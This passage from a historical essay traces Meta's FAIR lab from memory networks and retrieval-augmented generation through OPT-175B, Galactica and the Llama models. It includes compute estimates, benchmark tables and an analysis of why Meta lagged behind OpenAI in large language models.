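pᵢ = exp(u·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·mⱼ)

where u·mᵢ is large when the question and the sentence match. If three sentences have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Transformers use nearly the same calculation, called attention, to decide how much each token should draw on the others.

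Modern language models trace back mainly to Montreal, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published an attention method for translation in September 2014, rather than to FAIR. DeepMind also had its own memory system. LeCun told The Next Web that DeepMind "was working on a very similar idea exactly simultaneously" and posted its paper three days after FAIR's to avoid being completely scooped. Memory networks helped popularise an idea that three groups reached within about two months, and removing one group would have changed little. No leading language model uses memory networks in their original form.

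FAIR came closer to the transformer in May 2017, when Jonas Gehring and colleagues published a translation system built from convolutions and Dauphin's gates, with attention in every layer that produced the translation. It beat Google's word-by-word system and ran several times faster. Five weeks later, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*.

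Each convolutional layer combines only a few neighbouring words, so connecting distant words takes several layers. With a window of five words, six layers cover 25 words. A transformer can connect any two words in a single layer. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two original transformer models scored 27.3 BLEU, against 25.2 for FAIR's convolutional system, with about a third of the training computation.

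FAIR had most of the components, but Google found the combination that scaled. FAIR's system helped show that translation didn't need word-by-word processing, and Google's researchers cited it. They also cited a convolutional translation system DeepMind published in 2016, so they would have had a similar example even without FAIR's.

FAIR invented neither the transformer nor the residual network, or ResNet, though people sometimes credit it with the transformer and more often with ResNet. Kaiming He and three colleagues published ResNet in December 2015 at Microsoft Research in Beijing, and He joined FAIR the following year. A residual layer adds its result to its input, giving x + F(x), so it needs to learn only the change F. This made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers, and every major transformer uses the same shortcut. FAIR used it early, including in Dauphin's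 language model.

### Looking things up and predicting further ahead

In May 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues, mostly at FAIR, introduced retrieval-augmented generation. A language model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, and changing it means further training. Their system kept its facts outside the model, in 21 million passages from Wikipedia. One network turned a question into a list of numbers, and a search program found the passages with the most similar lists. A second network then wrote an answer from the question and those passages together. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

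p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. If the system gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 with each, its total probability is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Training adjusts the searching and the writing together.

Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update the system without retraining it by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. They asked it about 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

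Most chatbots that search the web or a company's files now do something like this, but they usually just paste the search results into the model's input and skip the joint training. The technique is therefore more a part of the products built around language models than of the models themselves. Google published a similar system, REALM, three months before FAIR did. Pasting search results into a prompt is also obvious enough that someone would have tried it as soon as models could follow instructions.

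Multi-token prediction came much later, in April 2024, and has had a more direct effect. Ordinary pretraining scores a model only on the next token. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at FAIR gave the model several output layers, so that at each position it also predicts the tokens after that. With n output layers, the error at position t is

−ln p₁(xₜ₊₁) − ln p₂(xₜ₊₂) − … − ln pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ)

where pₙ is the probability that the nth output layer gave to the correct token n places ahead. The extra terms reward the model for preparing what it will write next. With four output layers, a model of 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable ordinary model.

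The additional predictions also make the finished model faster. It can predict two tokens at once and check the second during its next step, so each correct guess adds a token with almost no extra computation. DeepSeek adopted the method for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and credited FAIR's paper, though its model predicted only one extra token and used a module DeepSeek designed itself. DeepSeek reported that 85% to 90% of the extra predictions were correct, which would give at most 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per step, and measured a speed-up of 1.8 times. In 2025, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo also used extra prediction layers.

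This is the clearest case of a competitor benefiting from FAIR's openness in the way Meta's 2025 review was meant to limit. DeepSeek took FAIR's idea and had it running in a leading open-weight model within eight months. Other researchers had already come close to the idea: Shazeer and two colleagues at Google trained models to predict several tokens ahead in 2018 to speed up text generation, and a Microsoft team used a similar training objective in 2020. DeepSeek would probably have found the speed-up without FAIR, but the evidence that the method also improves what a model learns might have taken longer to appear.

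### In what sense this makes FAIR frontier-capable

FAIR's open research makes it frontier-capable only in that other labs use its results in their frontier models. PyTorch is the strongest example, because OpenAI credited it with speeding up the company's research. Gated linear units are in more of the models but brought a smaller gain. FSDP and retrieval-augmented generation had close predecessors at Microsoft and Google, and memory networks closely resembled work at DeepMind.

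Without FAIR, large language models would probably have arrived later, perhaps by several months and conceivably by a year, mostly because researchers would have had worse tools. The substitutes would have come mainly from Google and Microsoft, which weren't founded out of fear of AGI either. This supports one part of the argument against Habryka, since much of the shared technology behind frontier AI didn't depend on founders who feared AGI.

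## Why the lab fell behind in language models from 2019 to early 2023

In July 2019 FAIR published a language model that matched or beat the best Google had released. In May 2022 its best general-purpose model roughly matched one that OpenAI had introduced two years earlier. Facebook's annual revenue rose from about $71 billion in 2019 to $118 billion in 2021, so a shortage of money at the company was not why the lab fell behind.

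### Measuring the lag

Meta's lag at a capability level c is

L(c) = M(c) − R(c)

where R(c) is the date on which a rival first reached that level and M(c) the date on which Meta first matched it. To use the formula, one has to decide which dates to compare and what counts as a match.

A lab can finish training a model long before announcing it. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in late 2020, about seven months after GPT-3 was published, but described it only in December 2021, about eighteen months after GPT-3. Outsiders often don't know when training ended, so publication dates are the practical way to measure how far behind a lab was, though they make a secretive lab look slower than it was.

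Deciding whether one model matches another is harder, because two models can score the same on one test and very differently on another. OpenAI also kept improving GPT-3 after 2020, so a lab could catch up with the original model and still be behind the one OpenAI was selling. If Meta hasn't matched a level yet, its lag so far is only a minimum, which grows every day.

### RoBERTa and BlenderBot

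The lab's July 2019 model, RoBERTa, was an improved version of BERT, which Google had introduced in October 2018. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict a selected 15% of the tokens in a passage, most of them hidden, using the words on both sides, whereas GPT models use only the words that come before. BERT is therefore good at classifying a text or finding an answer in it, usually after fine-tuning for that task, but it isn't suited to writing.

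*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but changed its training. It used ten times as much text (160 gigabytes instead of 16), processed more of it at each step, and hid different tokens each time the model saw a passage. It also dropped BERT's second exercise, judging whether one passage followed another. RoBERTa averaged 88.5 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, against 88.4 for XLNet, which researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon had published about five weeks earlier. On reading-comprehension questions from Chinese schools' English exams, RoBERTa scored 83.2% and BERT scored 72.0%.

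A training run of 100,000 steps took about a day on 1,024 V100s, the Nvidia GPU of the time. The final model had 500,000 steps, which would take about five days at the same speed. Each step covered roughly 8,192 passages of 512 tokens, so the model processed about 2.1 trillion tokens in all, counting each repeat. With its 355 million parameters, the formula C = 6ND gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.55 × 10⁸) × (2.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

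GPT-3 took 70 times as much.

FAIR therefore had early evidence that scaling worked. Liu and colleagues concluded that "mundane details like dataset size and training time" might matter as much as a model's design, and thought even their longest training run had stopped too soon. Six months later OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. Liu and colleagues left larger models for future work, and Google and OpenAI built them first. Google's T5, published in October 2019, had 11 billion parameters.

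FAIR's best-known language model of 2020 was BlenderBot, a chatbot it released in April, a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Its largest version had 9.4 billion parameters, about a nineteenth as many as GPT-3. FAIR pretrained it on Reddit conversations and fine-tuned it on small collections of dialogue that showed personality, knowledge or empathy. Facebook reported that 75% of evaluators would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot than with Meena, a chatbot Google had described in January.

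*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) later compared a small BlenderBot with OPT-175B, which was about 65 times larger. BlenderBot did slightly better on the kind of conversation it had been fine-tuned for, with a perplexity of 10.2 against 10.8 (lower is better). OPT-175B did better on conversations of a kind neither model had trained for, at 12.0 against 14.7. Fine-tuning gave a small model one skill with little compute, but size helped with tasks it had not been trained for. A lab that judged its models one skill at a time would have seen little reason to pay for larger ones.

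### OPT-175B and its logbook

FAIR did not begin training a model of GPT-3's size until late 2021. Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, later described a team of five engineers that formed around September of that year. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, the team had 1,024 GPUs and a three-month deadline. The GPUs were rented A100s, the successor to the V100. Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's biggest investor, said in *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation* that Meta had trained the model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

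Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, dates the training from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and gives its total computation as 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third more than the formula gives for GPT-3. On 992 GPUs, each sustaining 147 trillion operations a second, that much work takes

(4.3 × 10²³) ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds

or 34 days. It actually took about two months, so the GPUs were doing useful work for only a little over half of the time.

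Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook of the training run. Zhang and colleagues had to restart training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and they estimated that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. They replaced over 100 machines in two months.

The model's error also sometimes shot up during training, for reasons partly related to how computers store numbers. The team stored the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers to save memory. As pushpendre explains in *Lessons from OPT logbook*, the gradients, or slopes, that guide training are usually tiny, and 16-bit numbers handle very small values badly. The software therefore multiplies the error by a large factor before computing the gradients, and removes the factor before adjusting the parameters. When the error shot up, this factor also tended to collapse towards zero. The engineers restarted from an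 earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments at each step, which usually let training continue. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they changed back.

OPT-175B's scores largely followed GPT-3's published ones when averaged over 14 language tests with no worked examples in the prompt. Of the 16 tests Zhang and colleagues ran, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three, and results on the other three were erratic. One of its worst results was on MultiRC, a reading test, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published MultiRC score through OpenAI's paid service, so part of the difference may come from how the two labs ran the test.

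OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech but more likely to produce toxic text. The researchers suspected that both results came from the large amount of unmoderated social media in its training text. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, announced a month before OPT-175B's release, generally did better, and smaller versions of PaLM also beat OPT and GPT-3 models of similar size.

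OPT-175B followed instructions badly. Given a command, it tended to write a conversation that began with that command. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and suggested that the methods of InstructGPT might fix the problem with instructions. OpenAI had introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, in January 2022.

Meta released its OPT language models on 3 May 2022. It said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that too few researchers outside rich labs could study such models. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

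Meta released OPT, its attempt to match GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3 came out on 28 May 2020. Most of that delay, about fifteen months, came before the OPT team existed and before anyone at the lab had tried to match GPT-3. During that time, other FAIR researchers were training models of up to 13 billion parameters, along with a mixture-of-experts model of 1.1 trillion. The OPT team then needed about four months to prepare and train its model, and Meta released it about four months later.

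### Galactica

Meta's next large model was for scientists. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained *Galactica*, a model with 120 billion parameters, on several passes through 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. This dataset was about a third the size of GPT-3's, but the researchers had chosen its contents much more carefully. They thought much of the web text used to train other models didn't help with scientific tasks.

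Galactica's developers put worked solutions between special markers in the training text so that the model learned to write out intermediate steps. It scored 20.4% on competition mathematics problems, against 8.8% for PaLM, a model more than four times its size. On exam questions in mathematics, it scored 41.3%, against 35.7% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. The comparison with PaLM favored Galactica, though. In June 2022 Google had described Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics and scientific papers, which scored 33.6% on the same competition problems.

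Meta put a demo of Galactica online on 15 November 2022 and took it down two days later, after people posted examples of confident scientific nonsense, some of it offensive. The code stayed available, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and asked whether the critics were happy.

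OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Galactica, it invented facts, but it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then in charge of FAIR, said that people had expected a product that could write their papers, while Meta had meant to share a research project and hadn't published a guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica made things up less often than other models. Her account is plausible but incomplete, because ChatGPT was also easier to use. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to answer requests in conversation and had warned users about its mistakes.

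### A general-purpose gap

By publication date, the lags look like this:

| Capability | Rival | Meta | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and classification tests | BERT (Google), October 2018 | RoBERTa, July 2019 | 9 months |
| The same tests, at a higher level | XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon), June 2019 | RoBERTa, July 2019 | About 1 month |
| Open-ended chat, as rated by people | Meena (Google), January 2020 | BlenderBot, April 2020 | 3 months |
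| A wide range of language tasks without fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| Exam questions in mathematics | Chinchilla (DeepMind), March 2022 | Galactica, November 2022 | Under 8 months |

When FAIR set out to match a rival in a particular ability, it usually did so in less than a year, and sometimes it surpassed the rival. It was slow to build one large general-purpose model, the kind that ended up mattering most.

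### Whether Facebook had the hardware

Facebook could have trained a model like GPT-3 on computers it already owned. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (January 2022) describes the cluster its researchers had been using. Facebook designed it in 2017, and it had 22,000 V100s, the type of GPU OpenAI used for GPT-3.

A V100 can in theory do 125 trillion low-precision operations a second, but no real training run comes close to that. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later put the speed of GPT-3's training at 24.6 trillion operations a second per GPU, about a fifth of the maximum. At that speed, the whole cluster would have needed

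(3.15 × 10²³) ÷ (22,000 × 2.46 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁵ seconds

or 6.7 days.

A week is too optimistic, because it assumes that every GPU works on one model and nothing breaks. FAIR's own software may also have been slower. RoBERTa's day on 1,024 GPUs implies only about 10 trillion operations a second for each. Facebook may not have had all 22,000 GPUs in 2020 either, since Meta gave the total in January 2022 and didn't say when it had installed them. The table allows for these doubts:

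| GPUs assigned to the model | At GPT-3's speed | At RoBERTa's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (the whole cluster) | 7 days | 17 days |
| 5,000 | 30 days | 73 days |
| 2,200 (a tenth of the cluster) | 67 days | 166 days |

Even if failures had doubled the longest of these times, as they nearly did for OPT-175B, training would have taken eleven months, less than half the lag.

Meta's description of the cluster seems to contradict this. It said that a model with tens of billions of parameters took nine weeks to train on its older systems and would take three on the new one. But such a model must have used only a small part of the older cluster. For example, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, which about 670 V100s could do in nine weeks at GPT-3's speed. The cluster's networking may have made it hard to use many more GPUs on one model. If so,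 the obstacle was how Facebook had connected its GPUs and the software it ran on them, and it had the money and engineers to improve both.

Memory wasn't an obstacle to training a model of GPT-3's size. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one takes 2,800 gigabytes, which software from Nvidia or Microsoft could have spread over 88 of the 32-gigabyte V100s Facebook had used for RoBERTa.

### Thirty-five thousand jobs a day

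Meta also said that the old cluster ran 35,000 training jobs a day. If it was fully busy, the average job used

22,000 × 24 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 15 GPU-hours

which is one GPU running overnight. GPT-3 needed about 3.6 million GPU-hours, as much as 236,000 of those jobs.

FAIR's researchers shared its computing cluster much as a university department would share a supercomputer, which suited the hands-off lab that LeCun had set up. Most of them worked on vision, speech, translation or robotics, where a small experiment could lead to a publication. Training a model like GPT-3 would have meant asking hundreds of researchers to do without much of the cluster for weeks so that one team could train a language model. FAIR had more than the ten thousand GPUs that Dario Amodei wanted for one model at OpenAI, but nobody with his conviction seems to have had the power to commit that many to a single model.

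The choice to share out the computers this way still needs explaining, because Facebook could have reserved a tenth of the cluster for two months without much harm to other projects.

### What the lab's leaders thought of scaling

One reason the lab fell behind was LeCun's opinion of GPT-3. In October 2020, after the medical company Nabla had tested GPT-3 as a doctor's assistant and found it unsafe, he wrote on Facebook that people had unrealistic expectations of large language models. He compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up these models to trying to reach the Moon by building aeroplanes that fly ever higher. Such aeroplanes might break altitude records, he said, but reaching the Moon requires a completely different approach.

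Someone who believes this can still find GPT-3 useful but has no reason to reorganise a lab around it. LeCun no longer managed FAIR by then, so his opinion alone couldn't have stopped a project. Jérôme Pesenti, who did, had different doubts. He told Wired in December 2019 that larger models tended to work better, but that the cost of the biggest experiments was growing tenfold every year, which couldn't continue. Experiments then cost millions of dollars, and he thought nobody could afford hundreds of millions. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, which it released a little over three years later.

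The best counterevidence is the SuperCluster, which suggests that somebody at Facebook expected models to grow. Meta said it had decided in early 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, to design a new system that could train models with more than a trillion parameters. But the company doesn't seem to have had a single large language model in mind. It listed translation, detecting harmful content and augmented reality among the uses, and some of Facebook's largest models ranked posts and advertisements and had most of their parameters in enormous tables. The first 6,080 A100s were ready only in January 2022, about two and a half weeks after the OPT team had finished training on rented ones.

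### Ordinary processors and the metaverse

Meta was also behind in the hardware for its products. Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), which drew on a company memo and twelve people familiar with the changes, reported that Meta ran most of its AI work on central processing units (CPUs) until 2022. CPUs are the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, and they do such work slowly. Meta had also designed its own chip for running finished models, but it cancelled the chip's large-scale introduction and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022, according to one of the sources. It then had to redesign its data centres, because the GPU systems needed 24 to 32 times the networking capacity, as well as liquid cooling.

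The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Meta's bizarre AI infrastructure choice*, criticised Meta for running smaller recommendation models on CPUs even though GPUs would have been much cheaper overall. Meta made its money from recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements users see. In February 2023 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that "basically all" of its AI capacity was going to advertisements, feeds and short videos.

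The shortage explains why Meta had no chatbot ready to offer hundreds of millions of people in late 2022, but not why FAIR hadn't trained a model like GPT-3, since the lab had its own GPU cluster and could rent more GPUs. The shortage may have had an indirect effect, because executives busy with slow advertising systems had less reason to think about a research model.

People often blame the metaverse, the plan for virtual worlds that led Mark Zuckerberg to rename the company in October 2021. When he announced the SuperCluster, he said in a statement quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Meta, with metaverse in mind, unveils AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) that "the experiences we're building for the metaverse require enormous compute power". According to Reuters, Peter Thiel, an early DeepMind investor, told Zuckerberg before leaving Meta's board in early 2022 that the company was giving the metaverse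 too much attention. Thiel was warning him about competition from TikTok, not OpenAI.

Meta could afford to train a language model despite its spending on the metaverse. Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, lost $10.2 billion in 2021. At $3 an hour, roughly what cloud companies charged for a V100, GPT-3's 3.6 million GPU-hours would have cost about $11 million, or about 0.1% of that loss. Zuckerberg's attention was more limited than the company's money. He had been interested in virtual reality since at least 2014, so it may have distracted him in 2020 too, but the company's big shift toward the metaverse came only after the OPT team had started work.

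### Criticism and reorganisation

Meta had reason to worry about how the public would react to its chatbots. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, which was based on OPT-175B, online for Americans to try, and journalists soon got it to insult Zuckerberg. Galactica was badly received that November. The following February, Meta made researchers apply for access to the first Llama. LeCun said this was because "people threw vitriol at our face" after Galactica.

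In January 2023, ZDNet reported LeCun's view that Google and Meta had more to lose than a start-up from a system that makes things up. Google was also cautious and had kept its own chatbots from the general public. Fear of criticism is a reason not to release a model, but a lab can still train one without telling anybody, as DeepMind did with Gopher. This fear probably delayed a Meta chatbot in 2022, but there is little sign that it delayed OPT-175B, which Meta released with a frank list of its faults.

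Meta also reorganised its AI units late in this period, in the spring of 2022, and Reuters reported that more than a dozen executives left over several months. In June Pesenti announced his departure, and FAIR became part of Reality Labs. These changes may have slowed the lab in the second half of 2022 and made it harder to turn research into products, but the OPT team had already released its model by then.

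Any explanation of the 23-month lag has to cover the period from May 2020 to September 2021, when Facebook had the computers and GPT-3's published method but no team trying to match it. The renaming, the reorganisation and Galactica's reception all came later, so they can't explain it. Doubts about scaling and the division of the cluster among small projects were there from the start, and they reinforced each other, because a lab's leaders have no reason to take computers away from a thousand small models if they don't think one huge model is worth much more.

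### Fear of AGI or faith in scaling

Amodei believed that AGI was dangerous, near and reachable by scaling, and FAIR's leaders shared none of these beliefs. Any of these differences could explain why the lab fell behind, but other companies' records help show which ones mattered.

Several organisations without founders who feared AGI trained models of GPT-3's size sooner than FAIR did. Naver, a South Korean search company, announced one with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released one with 178 billion that August, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion in October. A company could follow OpenAI quickly without fearing AGI or believing it was near, as long as GPT-3 had convinced it that a very large language model was worth the cost.

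DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg feared AGI, trained Gopher well before FAIR began work on OPT-175B. This fits the idea that people who take AGI seriously react faster to signs of progress towards it. But DeepMind could also give a large share of its computing to one project more easily than FAIR could, as it had for AlphaGo, so fear may not have been the reason.

FAIR mainly lacked belief in scaling and a person who both held that belief and controlled the computers. But the examples of Naver, AI21 and Microsoft don't refute Habryka, because each company started from a result that OpenAI had already published, and at OpenAI, Amodei both believed in scaling and feared AI.

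## How Meta caught up with Llama, and whose methods it used

FAIR's next attempt at a general-purpose model came from a small group, most of it in the lab's Paris office. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) had 14 authors and presented models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The largest was little more than a third the size of OPT-175B.

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT, but seems to have started work on it about two months before ChatGPT came out. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they had used 2,048 A100 GPUs for about five months, which puts the start around September 2022.

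They trained only on text that anyone could download, whereas GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla had used some private collections. Two thirds of it came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest came from another filtered copy of the web, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Publicly available text can still be under copyright, and one of the book collections, Books3, consisted largely of pirated copies.

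The 65-billion-parameter model processed about 380 tokens a second on each GPU. Its 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took

(1.4 × 10¹²) ÷ (380 × 2,048) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁶ seconds

or 21 days. At six operations per parameter per token, each GPU was doing about 149 trillion operations a second, almost exactly the OPT team's 147 trillion. The hardware was no faster, but the team had divided the computation between parameters and text very differently.

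### How much text a model needs

Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In January 2020, OpenAI's influential *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave formulas for how error falls with scale. It recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of text and stopping well before the error levelled off. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher was much larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

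DeepMind then trained more than 400 models to check the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the penalty for too few parameters, and the term with D is for too little text. When the computation is fixed, adding parameters reduces the first penalty but leaves less text, which increases the second. The best model has the lowest total. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time N and D had to grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best model has roughly three times the parameters and trains on roughly three times the text.

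"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models," DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, attributes much of its disagreement with OpenAI to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used the same schedule length for every model and taken the error partway through a run as the result for a shorter one. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

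Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much computation as training Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues paired 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, and 67 billion with 1.5 trillion. These figures are the basis of the rule of thumb that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives C = 120N², so the best size is

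N = √(C/120)

OPT-175B used 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. For that much compute, DeepMind's rule would have recommended a model with about 60 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, close to the largest LLaMA. The OPT team could not have used the rule because they finished training in January 2022 and DeepMind published it in March.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
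| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21.5 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 |
| LLaMA, smallest | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |

Only the largest LLaMA follows DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for reducing the training error on a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a small model. By DeepMind's figures, a model with 10 billion parameters should get about 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. They spent more on training so that the models would be cheaper to use.

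### How good LLaMA was

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single V100. Training it took 135,168 GPU-hours. Touvron and colleagues put OPT-175B, which had only roughly matched GPT-3, at 809,472 hours on the same type of GPU, about six times as many. Meta released the two models less than ten months apart, so the improvement came mainly from knowing better how to train one. Meta followed Chinchilla in training a smaller model on more text, and it also used better data filtering and an improved version of the transformer. Touvron and colleagues didn't measure how much each change contributed.

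The largest LLaMA had mixed results against the best published models of 2022. It beat Chinchilla on four of the five common-sense tests for which DeepMind had reported results, and it answered more general-knowledge questions correctly. On MMLU it scored 63.4%, behind Chinchilla's 67.5% and PaLM's 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues thought this might be because they had trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the other developers had used up to two terabytes of books. LLaMA was close to the best models DeepMind and Google had published about eleven months earlier, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released eighteen days after LLaMA, scored 86.4% on MMLU.

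### GenAI, and the founding of Mistral

Three days after releasing LLaMA, Meta announced the product group that became GenAI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, was to lead it and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the group would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company.

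ChatGPT's influence is much clearer here than in LLaMA. Prakash (2023) described the group as part of large technology companies' rush to respond to ChatGPT's success. In April Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that he, Cox and Mark Zuckerberg were spending "most" of their time on the new team, according to Fortune (2023). He also felt confident that Meta was "at the very forefront". That was a fair description of some of its research, but Meta had nothing like GPT-4, which had come out three weeks earlier.

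Meta was already losing some of the people who had made LLaMA. In April 2023 two of the model's authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral AI in Paris with Arthur Mensch, a lead author on DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. That September Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model and reported that it beat a version of Meta's newest model nearly twice its size. By spring 2025 only three of LLaMA's 14 authors still worked at Meta.

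### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time under a licence that allowed most commercial use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists its authors' affiliation as GenAI, not FAIR. Its 68 authors included six who had worked on LLaMA and eight of the nine behind Galactica, a language model that had embarrassed Meta.

The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 68.9% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. On school arithmetic problems it scored 56.8%, almost level with GPT-3.5's 57.1%. But it solved only 29.9% of a set of short programming problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% and GPT-4 67.0%.

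Llama 2 was also Meta's first large effort at tuning a model from human feedback. Contractors compared answers in pairs to train the reward model. If this model gives the preferred answer a score r₁ and the other answer r₂, its error is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in gated linear units. Scores of 2 and 1 give an error of about 0.31. If the model has the two answers the wrong way round, the error is 1.31. Touvron and colleagues took this formula from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and added a margin, which they subtracted from r₁ − r₂. The margin was larger when the contractor had a strong preference. With a margin of 1, scores of 2 and 1 give an error of 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

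Meta collected 1.4 million of the 2.9 million comparisons it listed. About 12% of the total came from collections that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Meta used the public data to get its first reward models working while it was still collecting its own, and then kept the public data in the mixture.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on 23 July. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times the computation used for Llama 2.

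Meta chose the model's size with DeepMind's procedure. Its researchers trained small models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, fitted a curve to the errors at each budget, and took the size with the lowest error on the curve. They then extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times larger than the biggest in the experiment, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta's experiments, which used its own data, suggested that moderate departures from the best size would raise the error only slightly.

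Training used up to 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta reported for each GPU, the run needed

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds

or 26 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that would be about $80 million, before counting failed experiments and staff.

The engineering had improved greatly since OPT-175B. During one 54-day period, hardware faults and other problems unexpectedly interrupted the Llama run 419 times, but engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The GPUs did useful work more than 90% of the time. The OPT team had restarted its much smaller run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and its GPUs did useful work for little more than half of that period.

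Meta compared the finished model with its main rivals on 16 tests. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Short programming problems | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
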